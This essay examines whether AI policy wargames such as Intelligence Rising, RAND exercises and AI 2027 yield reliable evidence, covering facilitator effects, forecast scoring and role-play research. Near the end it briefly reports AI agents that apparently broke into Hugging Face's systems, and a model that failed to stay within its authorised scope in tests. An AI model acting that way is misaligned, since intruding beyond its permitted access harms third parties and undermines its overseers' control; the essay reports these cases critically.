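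Forty-three games ought to allow much firmer conclusions than four. They would if each had a different facilitator. Games with the same facilitator tend to resemble one another, so each additional one tells an analyst less. Statisticians describe the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between facilitators. A correlation of 0 means that the facilitator makes no difference, and 1 means that the facilitator determines everything. The design effect is the number by which to divide the sample to allow for this:

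design effect = 1 + (games per facilitator − 1) × intraclass correlation

According to an appendix by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, each of the three facilitators ran 10 to 12 games alone, and they shared the other ten. It is therefore reasonable to treat the 43 games as evenly split, at about 14.3 each. If the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 13.3 × 0.2, or about 3.7, and the 43 games provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. The 0.2 is an assumption, so the table includes other values. It also shows the results if ten people had shared the facilitating.

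| Intraclass correlation | Effective sample, 3 facilitators | Effective sample, 10 facilitators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 16 |

With three facilitators and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 15, even after a thousand games. Adding a fourth facilitator would soon increase it more than another year of games with the same three.

The paper reports that no team delayed deploying an AI system because of imminent safety concerns. For zero cases in 43 independent games, the exact interval extends to about 8 per cent. If the effective sample is 12, it extends to about 26 per cent. Such delays might therefore be very rare in this game, or they might happen in as many as one game in four under other facilitators. A facilitator would probably remember a team that held back a powerful system at the last moment, so the missing forms affect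 this count less than they would most others.

The formula also doesn't account for the lessons the facilitators shared with each other. If these led all three to rule in the same way, the measured differences between them would shrink, making the correlation look small and the effective sample look large, even though every game would still contain their shared error. An interval can't correct for that error, the two-action limit, or any bias from who took part.

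### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is for the facilitator to fill in the form after every game and write down the reason for each important ruling. This takes time at the end of a tiring day, which is presumably why facilitators often didn't do it.

Swapping facilitators is harder. They need to know about AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers, and existing facilitators have recruited new ones through their own professional networks. The team has been growing since 2023. Organisers who add facilitators should also have each one run games with different kinds of players. If one facilitator takes the student groups and another takes the companies, organisers can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the facilitator or the players.

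In a less expensive version, which borrows Epstein's method, facilitators would exchange logs of players' actions, with the outcomes removed, and rule on them again. If they reversed one another's rulings on nationalisation a third of the time, everyone would know not to draw conclusions from how nationalisation turned out. The exercise wouldn't show how the game would have gone after a different ruling, because the players would have reacted to it. Another option, which Epstein takes from the wargame designer Tom Mouat, is for several people to estimate an action's odds separately, reveal their estimates at the same time and use the median. This slows the game down, and in Epstein's test with four AI models, the spread of the estimates didn't show which rulings were fragile.

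Independent replication can mean rerunning the same game with a new team or building a different game about the same question. If a new team ran Intelligence Rising from its written rules, similar results would suggest that the original facilitators weren't responsible for them, but the team would still be using the same technology tree and racing companies. Testing those requires a different game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves want to see games built and run by other teams. This remedy takes the most work. Intelligence Rising needed two design workshops and then about a year and a half of work on the online version. A second team that shared the first team's beliefs about AI could do all that work and still build in the same assumptions.

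Blind coding, of the kind suggested for the concealment runs, is easier to arrange. The organisers should report how well the two coders agreed, but simple percentages can mislead. If each coder finds an arms race in 36 of 40 games, they might agree on 34 games, or 85 per cent. But two coders who each said "arms race" at random nine times in ten would agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved. Here it is 0.03 divided by 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor. Two coders would need some 400 hours to listen once to 200 hours of play, and more if the four teams were talking in separate rooms, so coding a random sample of the games would be a sensible compromise.

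Published rules and transcripts would let outsiders do this work. The rules should usually be public, though future players could then study them. Transcripts are harder to publish because RAND's players include serving officials, who might say much less about shutting down infrastructure or confronting China if they expected to see it in print. Organisers could instead publish an anonymised log of actions, rulings and reasons, and let an outside reviewer read the full notes in confidence.

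Organisers can fix an analysis plan in advance with very little effort, stating what they will count, which games they will include and what result would surprise them. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out games that used a new set of policy rules introduced in 2023. This was reasonable because those games worked differently, but a plan written beforehand would have shown that the decision didn't depend on the games' results. A plan can also help in a series like RAND's, where organisers learn as they go. They could keep improving the scenario but number the versions and count each one separately. They would then have fewer runs of each version, and comparing two policies takes many more runs than describing what groups do under one.

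### Would this remove the surprises?

Many wargamers would object that designers can only use a standardised game to answer questions they already knew to ask. Downes-Martin warns that methods which assume we already understand a situation "preclude the discovery of insights". This is a serious worry for advanced AI, which nobody understands well. A rulebook that gave every treaty a 60 per cent chance of surviving would make facilitators consistent, but it would put one person's guess into every game and prevent a clever team from designing a more durable treaty. Epstein says that his test measures how much rulings vary, not which ones are right.

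The objection applies to some remedies more than others. Players are just as free to do something unexpected when a notetaker is recording them, when strangers will code the transcript or when the facilitator is new. New facilitators and players from other backgrounds should produce more surprises, because they haven't learned how the game normally goes. Committing to an analysis plan in advance doesn't prevent discovery either. Epstein wrote down his predictions before seeing any results, and then found something he hadn't predicted: adjudicators could agree on how many actions succeed while disagreeing about which. Readers can believe this surprised him because his predictions were already on record.

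Fixed scenarios and rigid adjudication limit what players can do, so organisers can save them for later games. One run of a free-form game is enough to find a possibility worth knowing about, such as a company keeping a treaty alive by threatening to leave the country. Before claiming that companies usually have this power, the organisers should write the situation down, give it to other facilitators to run, and see how often the threat works again.

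## Can a wargame predict how AI technology will develop?

Players in Intelligence Rising can't discover how far away a breakthrough is, because the designers have already decided that. In the online version, the technology tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Research at the fourth and last level leads to what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Some groups of players may get there sooner than others, but none can find that the last level is impossible or that reaching it requires something missing from the tree.

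The earlier free-form games had no technology tree, so the facilitator decided how fast technology advanced, as Avin and colleagues state. In one game in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and press reports that somebody had developed AGI, but that date was mostly the facilitator's opinion. In RAND's exercises and the AI 2027 role-play, the scenario fixes the pace of progress.

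Written scenarios can be circular in the same way. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which give 512 possible worlds. The team then discarded those it found implausible or irrelevant, including those in which the US and China race each other without automated AI research. The remaining scenarios therefore can't show that an arms race requires automated research, because the team had assumed it. The team describes the scenarios as "not predictive".

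People might want a game to forecast a capability (AI will be able to replace software engineers by a certain date), the timing of its consequences (rivals will catch up within six months) or someone's choice (the president will nationalise the company). Role-play has some track record of forecasting choices, mostly in conflicts, but this isn't evidence that it can forecast technology.

Players can at least correct the designers' assumptions about AI capabilities. In the first published version of Intelligence Rising, talent was the scarce input to research. Computing power later became a dominant constraint on real AI companies, and the designers added separate rules for it after a participant asked for them. This improved the game, but the participant could have made the same point without playing, and the play didn't test whether computing power really was a constraint.

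The timing of AI development depends partly on how quickly governments and rivals react, but a wargame measures those reactions in turns, and its designers decide how much time a turn represents. In Intelligence Rising, a turn represents two years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example in which global stability falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, which is within about eight years. If a turn represented six months, the same moves would produce that fall within two years. Changing the turn length would change the dates, but it might not change the order of events or a finding that governments need more turns than companies to react.

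Timing also depends on facts the designers supply. The facilitators found that cutting off Taiwan's chip exports slows AI progress without stopping it. The designers assumed that a new chip factory in Arizona would be producing by 2026 or 2027. By the time the facilitators wrote the paper, they expected 2028, and they warn that a real disruption could be worse than those they modelled.

### Intelligence Rising's lucky guess

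Intelligence Rising is still the best example of an AI wargame that got the technology right. Its designers made AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates (the dates by which they gave each advance a 50% chance of having happened). They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected. The faster pace also kept the world's politics familiar, because less time passed in the game. To the designers' "chagrin", this pace proved more accurate than their real estimates. They also judge that the technology tree they designed in 2020 was a surprisingly reasonable model of progress up to 2024.

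The designers' actual forecasts were their median estimates, which were too slow. They had sped up the game for teaching and did not intend, at the time, to convince players that its pace was accurate, so that pace should not be counted as a successful forecast.

The forecast could also easily have been right by accident, because almost everyone underestimated the rate of AI progress in these years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which both experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark results for 2024 and 2025. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the same thing happened over the next 18 months. Anyone who had sped up an honest estimate for any reason, including to make the game more exciting, would have looked prescient.

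The designers also judged their own accuracy after the event. An outsider checking their verdict would need a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding which level of the tree each real system had reached. Without one, two reasonable people could put ChatGPT on different levels and reach different conclusions about the pace. The designers chose the pace before play began, so even a perfect match with real progress would be no evidence about what the 43 games added.

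The game's designers acknowledge that they missed several developments. The company teams were giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, but in reality start-ups led much of the most innovative work. The designers had picked Microsoft mainly because of its 2019 investment in OpenAI, but they didn't expect OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to become so important. They modelled a surge in the popularity of AI products in general but didn't anticipate ChatGPT. They are confident that they missed many other things.

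More runs wouldn't have revealed the importance of start-ups, because the list of teams was also an input. A free-form game in which players chose their own roles might have been more likely to reveal it. Even then, a player would have had to propose playing a start-up, and the facilitator would have had to let it win.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* is a fairer test because it was published in advance as a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they aimed for predictive accuracy and used wargames to help inform the scenario. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

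*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, estimates that reality is moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace on the quantitative predictions. At that speed, something that takes ten months in the scenario takes about fifteen in reality.

The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but the scenario gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months, and the real lead looked more like zero to two.

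They calculated the overall figure by averaging over categories of prediction, such as computing power and revenue. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent (or 84 per cent using the median). They chose categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central. That reason is sensible, but they made the choice after the results were known, and it moved the grade by at least ten points.

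By August the grade had risen. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. The project had removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. Removing them may be reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it makes the two grades hard to compare.

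METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that these estimates put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance by then.

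Other measures suggest slower progress than in AI 2027. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at OpenAI's data on the real research tasks its staff give to AI. The length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 implies. So in the autumn of 2026 a grader could judge the scenario months too slow or much too fast, depending on which measure they considered more important.

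None of these grades can be credited to wargames, which *AI 2027* lists as one influence alongside trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. Those earlier successes may explain a good deal, since a good forecaster would probably forecast well even without wargames. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote a detailed forecast of AI up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes that forecast as remarkably accurate, apart from errors such as dating American restrictions on chip exports to 2024 instead of 2022. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they started writing.

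If anything, the scenario has done worst in the areas where role-play seems most likely to have helped. In AI 2027's section on mid-2026, China merges its AI projects into a national effort. This hadn't happened, so in August the team called the section "more of a miss". The scenario's largest quantitative error was in its forecast of public attention to AI. But nobody can tell whether the games made AI 2027 better or worse, because there is no version written by the same people without them.

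### A proper test

A game's organisers could measure its contribution directly, by recording what the players believe before and after it.

Before anyone plays, the organisers would write perhaps twenty statements about the next year or two, each with a date, a threshold and a named source for checking it. An example is "By 31 December 2027, Epoch AI will have published a score of at least 80 per cent on benchmark X", rather than something as vague as "AI will transform software engineering". Each player would privately give a probability for every statement before the briefing, after the briefing and again after the game. Without the second set of answers, the organisers would credit the game with anything the players learned from the briefing.

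Players also need a comparison group. The organisers could recruit twice as many people as they need and choose at random who plays, while the others spend the same time reading and discussing the briefing. Random choice matters because people who volunteer for AI wargames may already hold unusual views. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compares survey forecasts with what happened, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks.

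Finally, the organisers should include a forecast that needs no players, such as a continuation of the recent trend. This is hard to beat. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow largely because he hedged between the older trend and a faster one that began in 2024, but progress stayed on the faster one. The organisers would have to choose their trend line in advance, since a line chosen afterwards will always look good.

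To compare the forecasts, they could use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each statement, it takes the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose a player gave a 40 per cent chance to something that then happened. The score is (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If the player had raised the probability to 60 per cent after the game, it would be 0.16. Here are four invented statements:

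| Statement | Happened? | Before play | After play | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a set score on a named benchmark | Yes | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| A company's revenue passes a set figure | Yes | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| A model completes half of a set of week-long tasks | Yes | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| A company reports that AI does all its research | No | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.278** | **0.148** | **0.125** |

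The player improved a great deal, but the trend line did better still and took up none of the participants' time. If the organisers reported only the player's improvement, the game would look like a success. The player had also just added 20 points to every answer. In a slower year, when only the benchmark statement came true, the same change would have worsened the player's score from 0.178 to 0.248.

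Some AI games are meant to make players expect faster progress, which can distort their forecasting scores. If Intelligence Rising works as its designers intended, its players will leave with higher probabilities for almost everything. In a period of fast progress, their Brier scores will improve even if they have learned nothing about which advances come first. The organisers should therefore include some of the many statements that a player who expects fast progress everywhere would get wrong. For the end of 2025, forecasters predicted a top SWE-bench score of 88 per cent and the best model got 81, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on GDP and employment.

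A serious test would also need many statements and many groups. Four statements about AI in the same year provide little more evidence than one, because fast progress that year would make most of them come true together. Players in the same run aren't independent either. Even so, the test would take much less work than designing a new game. The questionnaires might take each player half an hour, and the rest is mostly waiting to see which statements come true.

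### Conditions and long waits

Most forecasts drawn from a wargame are conditional, such as "if China blockades Taiwan, American AI progress will slow for two years" or "if there's a treaty, someone will break it". A forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs. If a game produced thirty such forecasts, and each condition had a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the organisers could expect to check about three.

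Organisers can write conditional forecasts in pairs, one for a world with a treaty by 2028 and one for a world without, so that one forecast in each pair can always be scored. They should also ask how likely the treaty is, since that forecast can be scored either way. But they can't test the forecast for the world that didn't happen, which may be the one that policymakers care about.

Even a correct conditional forecast doesn't show what the condition causes. Suppose players predict that if governments sign a treaty, there will be fewer dangerous AI projects a year later, and they turn out to be right. A terrible accident might have frightened governments into signing, and the same accident might have closed the projects down even without a treaty.

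Somebody also has to decide whether a forecast's condition was met. In August, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is reasonable, because it keeps technology separate from politics. But if a predicted event doesn't happen on time, the forecasters could say that somebody had slowed down on purpose. Unless they define a deliberate slowdown in advance, it will be hard to tell a wrong forecast from one whose condition wasn't met.

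Long horizons cause a similar problem. A game set over the next ten years can't be fully scored for ten years, by which time its designers will have rewritten it. AI 2027 deals with this by checking the early part of its scenario and adjusting the rest for speed. Its August estimate was that reality was moving at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a company could do without human programmers by mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, by early 2028.

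The adjustment assumes that the later part of the story is right apart from its speed. But the early part of AI 2027 mostly continues existing trends, and its boldest claim, the rapid jump to superhuman AI, comes later. A scenario could be accurate about revenue and benchmarks in 2025 and entirely wrong about that jump. Game organisers could set questions that can be checked after six months, one year and two years, and pick early ones that bear on the boldest claim, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research. They would still have to treat the ten-year forecasts as untested.

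### Did wargames foresee the Pacific war?

People who think wargames can predict the future often cite the US Naval War College, where officers between the world wars repeatedly played out a war against Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in World War II, later said that so many people had played out the war there in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks.

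He made the remark when he already knew how the war had gone. It also describes the range of possibilities the games covered, not how well they predicted events. If officers play out a war in a hundred different ways, at least one game will probably resemble what happens. The games would have counted as a forecast only if the officers had written down beforehand which course of events they thought likely. The games didn't identify the enemy either, because American planners had chosen Japan as the opponent before play began.

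The claim is weakest on technology. American commanders underestimated the range of Japan's best torpedo well into the war, and lost ships to it. Wargame players could hardly have discovered the torpedo's true range, because the rules could only give Japanese weapons the performance Americans believed they had. Players in the 1930s also had little reason to include an atomic bomb.

Historians often credit the games with helping to persuade the navy that its fleet couldn't cross the Pacific in one quick dash and would have to capture bases along the way. That lesson followed from distances, fuel and repairs, which the designers could measure and put into the rules. Designers of AI games have no comparable measurements for the upper levels of a technology tree.

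Many of the college's records survive, so a historian could test the claim properly by listing every expectation that officers wrote down before December 1941 and counting both the successes and the failures.

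## Do players behave as real decision-makers would under pressure?

Even if players can't find out when a technology will arrive, they might show what people would do once it arrives. Most published lessons from AI wargames are about this kind of behavior, such as companies racing one another, governments reacting late and agreements falling apart. Applying these lessons to the real world requires assuming that players choose roughly as the people who actually hold their roles would.

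The strong form of the claim that players behave realistically is that they make the same decisions as real decision-makers would, such as whether to release a risky model. A more modest form is that players respond to a change in the same direction as real executives would, for instance by cutting safety tests when a rival gets closer. The modest form could hold even if players were far too reckless in every run.

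### What makes players unlike the people they play

Players face no real consequences, and some games reward risk-taking. The online version of Intelligence Rising has formal conditions for a team to win and others under which everyone loses. A team that waits on the last turn may give up a win, and if it deploys an unsafe system, the game ends before it faces the consequences of an accident. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay in almost every game, and that imminent safety concerns never led a team to take it. This may reflect how AI companies would behave, or only that the game was about to end.

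The 43 games also compress time. They averaged under five hours each, and a turn covers two years. With four turns, a player acting as president has about an hour to deal with half a presidential term.

Players often know little about their roles. In the early games of Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues found that many players roughly understood the goals and powers of a US president, but not those of a technology company's chief executive or the head of an AI lab. The designers wrote character sheets to help, but these can't replace experience of running a company. Players' lack of knowledge is therefore a problem for games whose main lessons are about companies.

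Players' own opinions also make their portrayals less realistic. The facilitators noticed that even American players were bad at switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one after an election in the game. Portrayals of Republican presidents varied a lot, which the facilitators took to reflect uncertainty about how such a president would really behave. But the variation could equally reflect the players' different opinions of Republicans.

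Some games ask for very little acting. RAND's players, for example, only represent an office, so their choices are weak evidence of what any particular president would do. The quality of the acting seems to affect results. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, races led to last-minute negotiations more often when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically.

### Role-playing disputes that really happened

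Still, role-play has been surprisingly good at forecasting decisions. Most of the evidence comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who had people act out real disputes and compared the players' decisions with what had actually happened.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. In one, nurses went on strike over pay, and in another, managers at British Steel argued about whether to buy new plants. Everyone received the same description of a dispute and the same list of possible decisions. One set of participants, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, used their expertise to do the same.

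The role-players were also mostly students. Each read about a single role and adopted it before reading about the dispute. In the sessions Green ran himself, players wore name badges, met formally or in private, and usually had 30 to 60 minutes. A group's decision counted as its forecast. If a group ran out of time, its members recorded the decision they thought it would have reached.

In a study of six disputes, forecasts from role-play were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for game theorists and 28 per cent for unaided judgement. Picking at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time. The study had 933 role-players, whose groups produced 158 forecasts, though the role-play results for four of the disputes came from earlier research by Armstrong and his colleagues.

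In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three disputes and left out one in which the opposing parties never met. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in the combined data.

| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play | Role-play groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 | 14 |
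| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 | 10 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 | 12 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| British Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 | 17 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 | 10 |
| Iraq, Syria and river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 | 10 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 | 22 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** | |

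Role-play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen one time in 256. People familiar with conflicts expected game theorists to do better. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate each method would be, and the median guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for novices playing roles.

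The students had never run a steel company or a nurses' union, yet they reached most of the same decisions as people who had. This suggests that people's decisions often depend more on their position and whom they have to deal with than on who they are. This finding is the best available argument for taking AI wargames seriously as evidence about behaviour.

But the study covers only eight disputes, however many groups played each one. Its role-players also chose from a short list of options, whereas players in Intelligence Rising invent their own policies. And an AI game involves many successive decisions. If each of four decisions independently had a 62 per cent chance of matching reality, all four would match only about 15 per cent of the time.

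The descriptions may also have contained hints, because some of their writers knew how the dispute had ended. Green based the British Steel description on a television documentary about the decision. People who only read the descriptions did little better than chance, so any hints must have been faint, but a group role-playing for an hour could notice an emphasis that a reader would miss. The football dispute is reassuring because Armstrong based its description on articles published before the negotiations began, and role-players still got the outcome right 60 per cent of the time.

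The dispute Green left out is the one most like an AI company's decision about safety. In it, a drug company's board decides what to do about one of its products, Panalba, while the consumers it might harm are absent. In Green's first study, 76 per cent of the role-playing groups matched the real board's choice, compared with 34 per cent of people using unaided judgement. The game theorists did better still, at 84 per cent, and Green suggests this was because the board behaved much like the self-interested actor of economic theory. The result is encouraging for games about companies, but it comes from a single case, and Armstrong had made up some details to make that case more extreme.

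### The critics, and who replied

Armstrong (2002) defended the first study in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, but he was not neutral. He had supplied data for the study and, with the journal editor's permission, had promised Green that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns.

One possible problem was that participants might have behaved as the researchers hoped. Armstrong replied that participants mostly try to look good, and that the game theorists had the most reason to do so because they gave their names. A simpler answer is that role-players who wanted to please the researchers would have needed to know what was decided in the real dispute, and almost none recognised it.

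Green ran the second study in response to a more serious criticism, that he might have picked disputes that didn't suit game theory. He worked out from game theorists' publications which kinds of conflict they thought they could forecast, then found three that fitted: the takeover, the pay-grade complaint and the 1975 quarrel between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates. The game theorists scored 39 per cent on these three, up from 26 per cent on the earlier five, while the role-playing students scored 63 per cent on the same three.

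*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of a commentary by the forecasting researcher George Wright, also mentions an objection by another commentator, Bolton, that designing a good role-play takes knowledge of game theory. Even if it does, a manager would get better forecasts by running the role-play than by asking a game theorist.

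Wright suggested that role-play works because people have experience of conflict that they don't think to apply until they are caught up in one. If he is right, role-play may work less well in AI games. The students could draw on experience in a pay dispute because nearly everyone has haggled or fallen out with a boss, but nobody has had to decide whether to switch off an AI system that might be deceiving them. Players could therefore be good at the politics of an AI crisis but poor at the parts that are new.

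Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that none of the commentators' concerns threatened his conclusion, but agreed that a replication by advocates of game theory would be valuable. Armstrong also asked for one.

The experiments also give a reason to trust some AI games more than others. Avin and colleagues cite a later study, by Green, Andreas Graefe and Armstrong, in which both experts and novices forecast very badly when they were only asked to imagine themselves in the other party's position. Forecasts became much more accurate when people took the roles and dealt with one another. Somebody plays China in Intelligence Rising, but everyone in RAND's standard exercise plays an American official, so the group's predictions of China's reaction are closer to imagining than to role-play. The exercise might still be a fair guide to what such officials would recommend, since the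 players argue with one another much as the British Steel managers did.

### Experiments with invented crises

Each of Green's disputes happened only once, so they can't show how decisions would have changed in different circumstances. To study that, researchers run an invented crisis many times and change one feature, as *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) recommends. Its example is the International Crisis Wargame, which the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* describes as an experimentally designed crisis game. The players form the cabinet of an imaginary country facing a nuclear-armed rival. In some runs they learn that their nuclear command system has a cyber weakness, and in some they have a cyber weapon that works against the rival's system.

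The same three researchers reported results from 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Fear about their own weakness gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous because it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Players decided in teams, so there were far fewer than 580 independent decisions (for example, 116 with teams of five).

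This result compares groups of players, so it can be useful even if players are more cautious or bolder than real ministers. It could still mislead if real ministers responded differently to the cyber weapon, perhaps because they had seen such weapons fail before.

SIGNAL, an online game from the University of California, Berkeley, and two American national laboratories, is closer to a laboratory experiment. Three players each lead a fictional country, and the researchers vary which nuclear weapons are available. Lawfare supports controlled games of this kind partly because designers' rulings could otherwise steer play towards a result that a sponsor wants. Players are much easier to find online, but most of them will never have any part in a real nuclear decision.

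Using students as players matters less if experienced leaders make decisions much as everyone else does. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled 162 comparisons from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. His finding supports the use of students, although his evidence doesn't come from teams playing through a crisis.

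Real decision-makers do differ from other people in some ways, and experience doesn't always make them more sensible. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), by Lior Sheffer and colleagues, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than other people to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent, and to stick with whichever policy was described as the status quo. If AI executives are similar, a student playing one might abandon an expensive training run that a real executive would finish.

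Green's nurses' dispute includes a similar small comparison. Two of the groups consisted of union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, while the other groups typically finished within an hour. When Green asked what they would have agreed in the end, both chose the decision that had actually been made. Two groups are very weak evidence, but it is plausible that novices reach the right answer too quickly, which would seriously distort a game about whether governments can keep up with AI.

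### Checks that organisers can run

The most direct check is to give the same scenario to matched groups of experts and novices, but this takes many participants. Suppose 40 per cent of novice teams and 60 per cent of expert teams would halt a dangerous training run. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the organisers would need about 97 teams of each kind. With four people to a team, they would have to find nearly 400 experts. Most organisers can only hope to detect very large differences, so if they find no difference, they shouldn't report that experts and novices behave alike.

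Even perfect agreement between the two groups would not show that players behave as real decision-makers would, because both groups are playing a game. Former officials and executives can help make the game more realistic by pointing out what it lacks. After play, organisers could ask them which decision they could not have made in office, and who would have stopped them. If three former officials all say that the Treasury would have blocked the plan, the organisers can add a Treasury player and see whether the result changes.

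Organisers who vary something between runs of a game need a manipulation check, which tests whether players noticed the difference. For example, they might tell players in half the runs that a rival lab is two weeks behind, and in the other half that it is a year behind. Halfway through the game, each player would privately write down the size of the lead. If the two sets of answers were about the same, similar behaviour in the two conditions would not be evidence of how leads affect safety.

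Organisers often claim that their games put players under pressure, and they can measure this with heart-rate monitors or a short questionnaire after each turn. But a player's heart may race only because they dislike speaking in front of important people. Organisers can learn more by varying the pressure, giving half the groups twice as long per turn. If those groups escalate much less, the timetable causes some of the escalation, and the organisers can ask whether real leaders would have more time.

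The last check is to compare play with documented decisions. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified American wargames from 1958 to 1972 and found that elite players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Real leaders in those years were also very reluctant, but the comparison is loose because players and presidents could have held back for different reasons. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues also warn that biases in game design, record-keeping and declassification can distort conclusions drawn from old games, according to a review from ISSF, a forum on international security.

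Green's method allows a tighter comparison, and AI safety researchers now have suitable cases. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who didn't know what OpenAI did next would have to write down what its leaders knew at the time. Researchers could then disguise the company, list five possible responses and have thirty groups play the scenario. They would have to exclude anyone who recognised the story, as Green did. A dozen such cases would provide better evidence about how well players represent AI companies than another hundred games set in the 2030s.

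### Intelligence Rising against the events of 2025 and 2026

The games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed ended in July 2024, so later events provide a rough test of the behaviours they describe.

Races between companies are easy to find. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classed GPT-6 Astra on 1 September as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. It began a limited release two days later, with the most powerful cyber capabilities restricted.

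The pauses of 2026 fit less well. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described how OpenAI had gone further and dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

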